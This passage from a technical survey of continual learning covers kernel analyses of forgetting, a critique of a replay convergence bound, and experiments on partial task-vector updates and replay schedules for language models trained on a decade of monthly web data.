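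The same algebra, applied in reverse, shows that some set of deliberately wrong labels makes SGD reach the offline solution exactly, but computing these labels requires all the data in advance. A practical version uses only past and current examples. For data in any order, Li and Hiratani bound the distance between its result and the offline solution by the accumulated errors of offline predictions on each new batch.

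The kernel approximation does not capture loss of plasticity. Because the kernel is fixed, an example has the same effect on the network after a million steps as at the start. *FIRE* notes that linear networks do not lose plasticity. A kernel analysis can therefore explain forgetting and order effects, but it cannot predict whether a real network, whose features change during training, will still be able to learn.

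### Replay without convexity

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Continual Learning with Adaptive Methods*, analysed replay for smooth losses that need not be convex. Let $f$ be the loss on a fixed set of old data and $g$ the loss on a fixed set of current data. Each step combines a gradient from stored examples with one from current examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla f_{\text{stored}}(\theta_t)-\beta\nabla g_{\text{current}}(\theta_t).$$

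With $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, their bound on the smallest expected squared gradient of $f$ during $T$ steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big(\text{initial excess loss}+\text{gradient variance}+\sum_t\mathbb E[\Gamma_t]\Big),$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is large when the two gradients conflict. They conclude that the old loss converges at the usual non-convex rate, $1/\sqrt T$, whenever $\beta<\alpha$.

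That condition is not sufficient. Let $f=\frac12\theta^2$, $g=\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\alpha=2\beta$. A learner that starts at $\theta=2$ moves towards the compromise at $\theta=1/3$, so the squared gradient of $f$ never falls below 1/9. The summed conflict grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, which cancels the factor in front of it. $\beta$ would have to be about $\alpha/30$ to achieve the claimed rate over a million steps. The learner would then end about 0.03 from the old optimum and learn almost nothing from the new data.

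The proof also assumes that stored examples give the right gradient on average over the random choice of memory. This is not enough once the learner has trained on a fixed memory, because its parameters then depend on which examples were stored. Suppose the old data are fair coin flips and the memory holds a single flip. Replay alone then drives $\theta$ to the stored value, 0 or 1. The gradient of the full old loss averages to zero over the two possible memories, but its square is 0.25 for both.

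The general bound with the summed conflict holds if the learner draws a new replay batch from all the old data each time. Even then, it does not limit forgetting, because it bounds only the smallest gradient reached during the run. A learner that starts at a minimum of the old loss, as in the paper's illustration, satisfies the bound before taking a step.

### The same examples in a different order

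Experiments can isolate the effect of order by keeping the examples fixed. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and ten kinds of text. They trained the model on a block of $L$ consecutive batches of one kind before switching to another. They call the change in the parameters over a block the task vector. After each block, they kept only a fraction $\lambda$ of this change and adjusted the optimiser's running averages in the same proportion. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary training.

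For blocks of 512 batches, they measured the average improvement over the original model on all ten kinds of text:

| Update after each block | Improvement (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Keep the whole change | 0.386 |
| Keep the whole change, with 60% of the learning rate | 0.412 |
| Keep 60% of the change | 0.463 |

With $L=1$, ordinary training did best and nearly matched training on fully mixed batches. Baumann and colleagues caution against comparing absolute scores across block lengths, because they evaluated the models at different points in the stream.

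A parabola shows why lowering the learning rate is a poor substitute for keeping only part of each block's change. Suppose the curvature is 1, the target alternates between 0 and 1, and each block has 512 steps of size 0.01. Ordinary training then moves the parameter 99% of the way to the target in each block. Reducing the step size to 60% of its original value still moves it 95% of the way, while keeping 60% of the change moves it only 60% of the way. The long-run average loss over both targets is 0.247 for ordinary training, 0.229 with the smaller step and 0.148 with the partial update, compared with 0.125 for the best compromise. The partial update works like a penalty for moving away from the old parameters, and it needs no old data.

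The 60% learning rate in the table was not tuned for that setting, so a comparison on 200 consecutive books is fairer. Keeping 40% of the change after each book gave 12% more improvement than ordinary training at the best learning rate tested. At the lowest learning rate, keeping only part of the change made the results worse. This fits the parabola, because small steps do not overshoot the compromise.

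The parabola suggests keeping a smaller fraction after longer blocks, but when the researchers trained a model from scratch, the best fraction rose from 0.6 for blocks of up to 256 batches to 0.8 for blocks of 1,024 or more. Shuffled data gave better results than every ordered stream in that experiment. Partial updates also require the loss to stay low on the straight line between the old and new parameters. This condition held throughout a long fine-tuning run, but Baumann and colleagues found severe loss barriers between general language models and versions with extensive further training on code.

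Li and Hiratani also tested their corrected labels on ordinary networks, recomputing the kernel as the features changed. They divided CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and trained on each example once. Plain SGD ended with 57% accuracy (chance is 50%). Correcting the labels using a stored 10% of the data raised this to 65%. Replaying the same number of stored examples raised it to 69% but used twice as many weight updates. When the examples came in random order, the correction did not clearly improve accuracy in a single pass, which suggests that it mainly repairs damage caused by the order of the examples.

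### Language models trained on a decade of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested continual learning on 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with three billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month and divided another 330 billion equally among the remaining months. For comparison, they retrained a model from scratch about every two years on all the data up to that point, which took 2.6 times as much computation in total.

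The table gives the excess loss (in log-perplexity) over the model retrained on all months up to July 2024, so lower is better. A "falling learning rate" means that the peak learning rate is lower each month.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, falling learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half new data, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
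| Half replay, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

This ordering agrees with the theory of slow drift. Training only on new data resembles tracking and does best on current and later months. Giving every month an equal share resembles joint training, which retains old months well but does worse on the current one. The learning rate has the same trade-off as the step size in tracking, since lower peak learning rates improved retention but worsened results on the current month.

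The comparison with retraining favours the continual learner in two ways. The retrained models can be up to two years out of date, and none saw more than 220 billion tokens. When the continual learner was also limited to 220 billion tokens in total, half replay was slightly worse than retraining in all three columns.

The best amount of replay also depends on how fast a subject changes. These are the excess losses on current material from four sources:

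| Source | New data only | Half replay | Equal share | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

PyTorch appeared in 2016, so many replayed pages predate it. NumPy is older and mathematics changes slowly, so old pages on those subjects remain useful. One model has to learn all four sources, but no single window or replay share can suit them all.

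Replay can also help a network learn new material, for reasons drift theory does not capture. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replaying general data from earlier training can improve learning in a new domain, most of all when the earlier training contained little material from that domain. Under drift bounds, data so unlike the new domain would mainly add error. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) notes that developers often combine replay with raising the learning rate again for new data, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two.

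### Bounds for a network with billions of parameters

None of the bounds in the earlier sections gives a usable number for a network of this size. The tracking floor grows without limit as $\mu$ goes to zero. The bound for a recent window depends on the VC dimension, which for common architectures is at least of the order of the number of parameters. For a binary classifier with a VC dimension of three billion, an excess error of 0.19 would require a window of about 190 billion independent examples and a drift of no more than $3\times10^{-13}$ per example, even ignoring the bound's constants. Recursive least squares would need a matrix of about 36 exabytes.

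Bounds that do not depend on the number of parameters, such as the $1/k$ rate for random task orders, apply to neural networks only under the kernel approximation. Stability bounds allow non-convex losses, but they can grow exponentially with the number of later tasks when step sizes are restarted.

Developers therefore have to choose replay shares and learning rates by experiment. Li, Armandpour and colleagues tuned theirs on only the first ten months of data, as they would have to in deployment.
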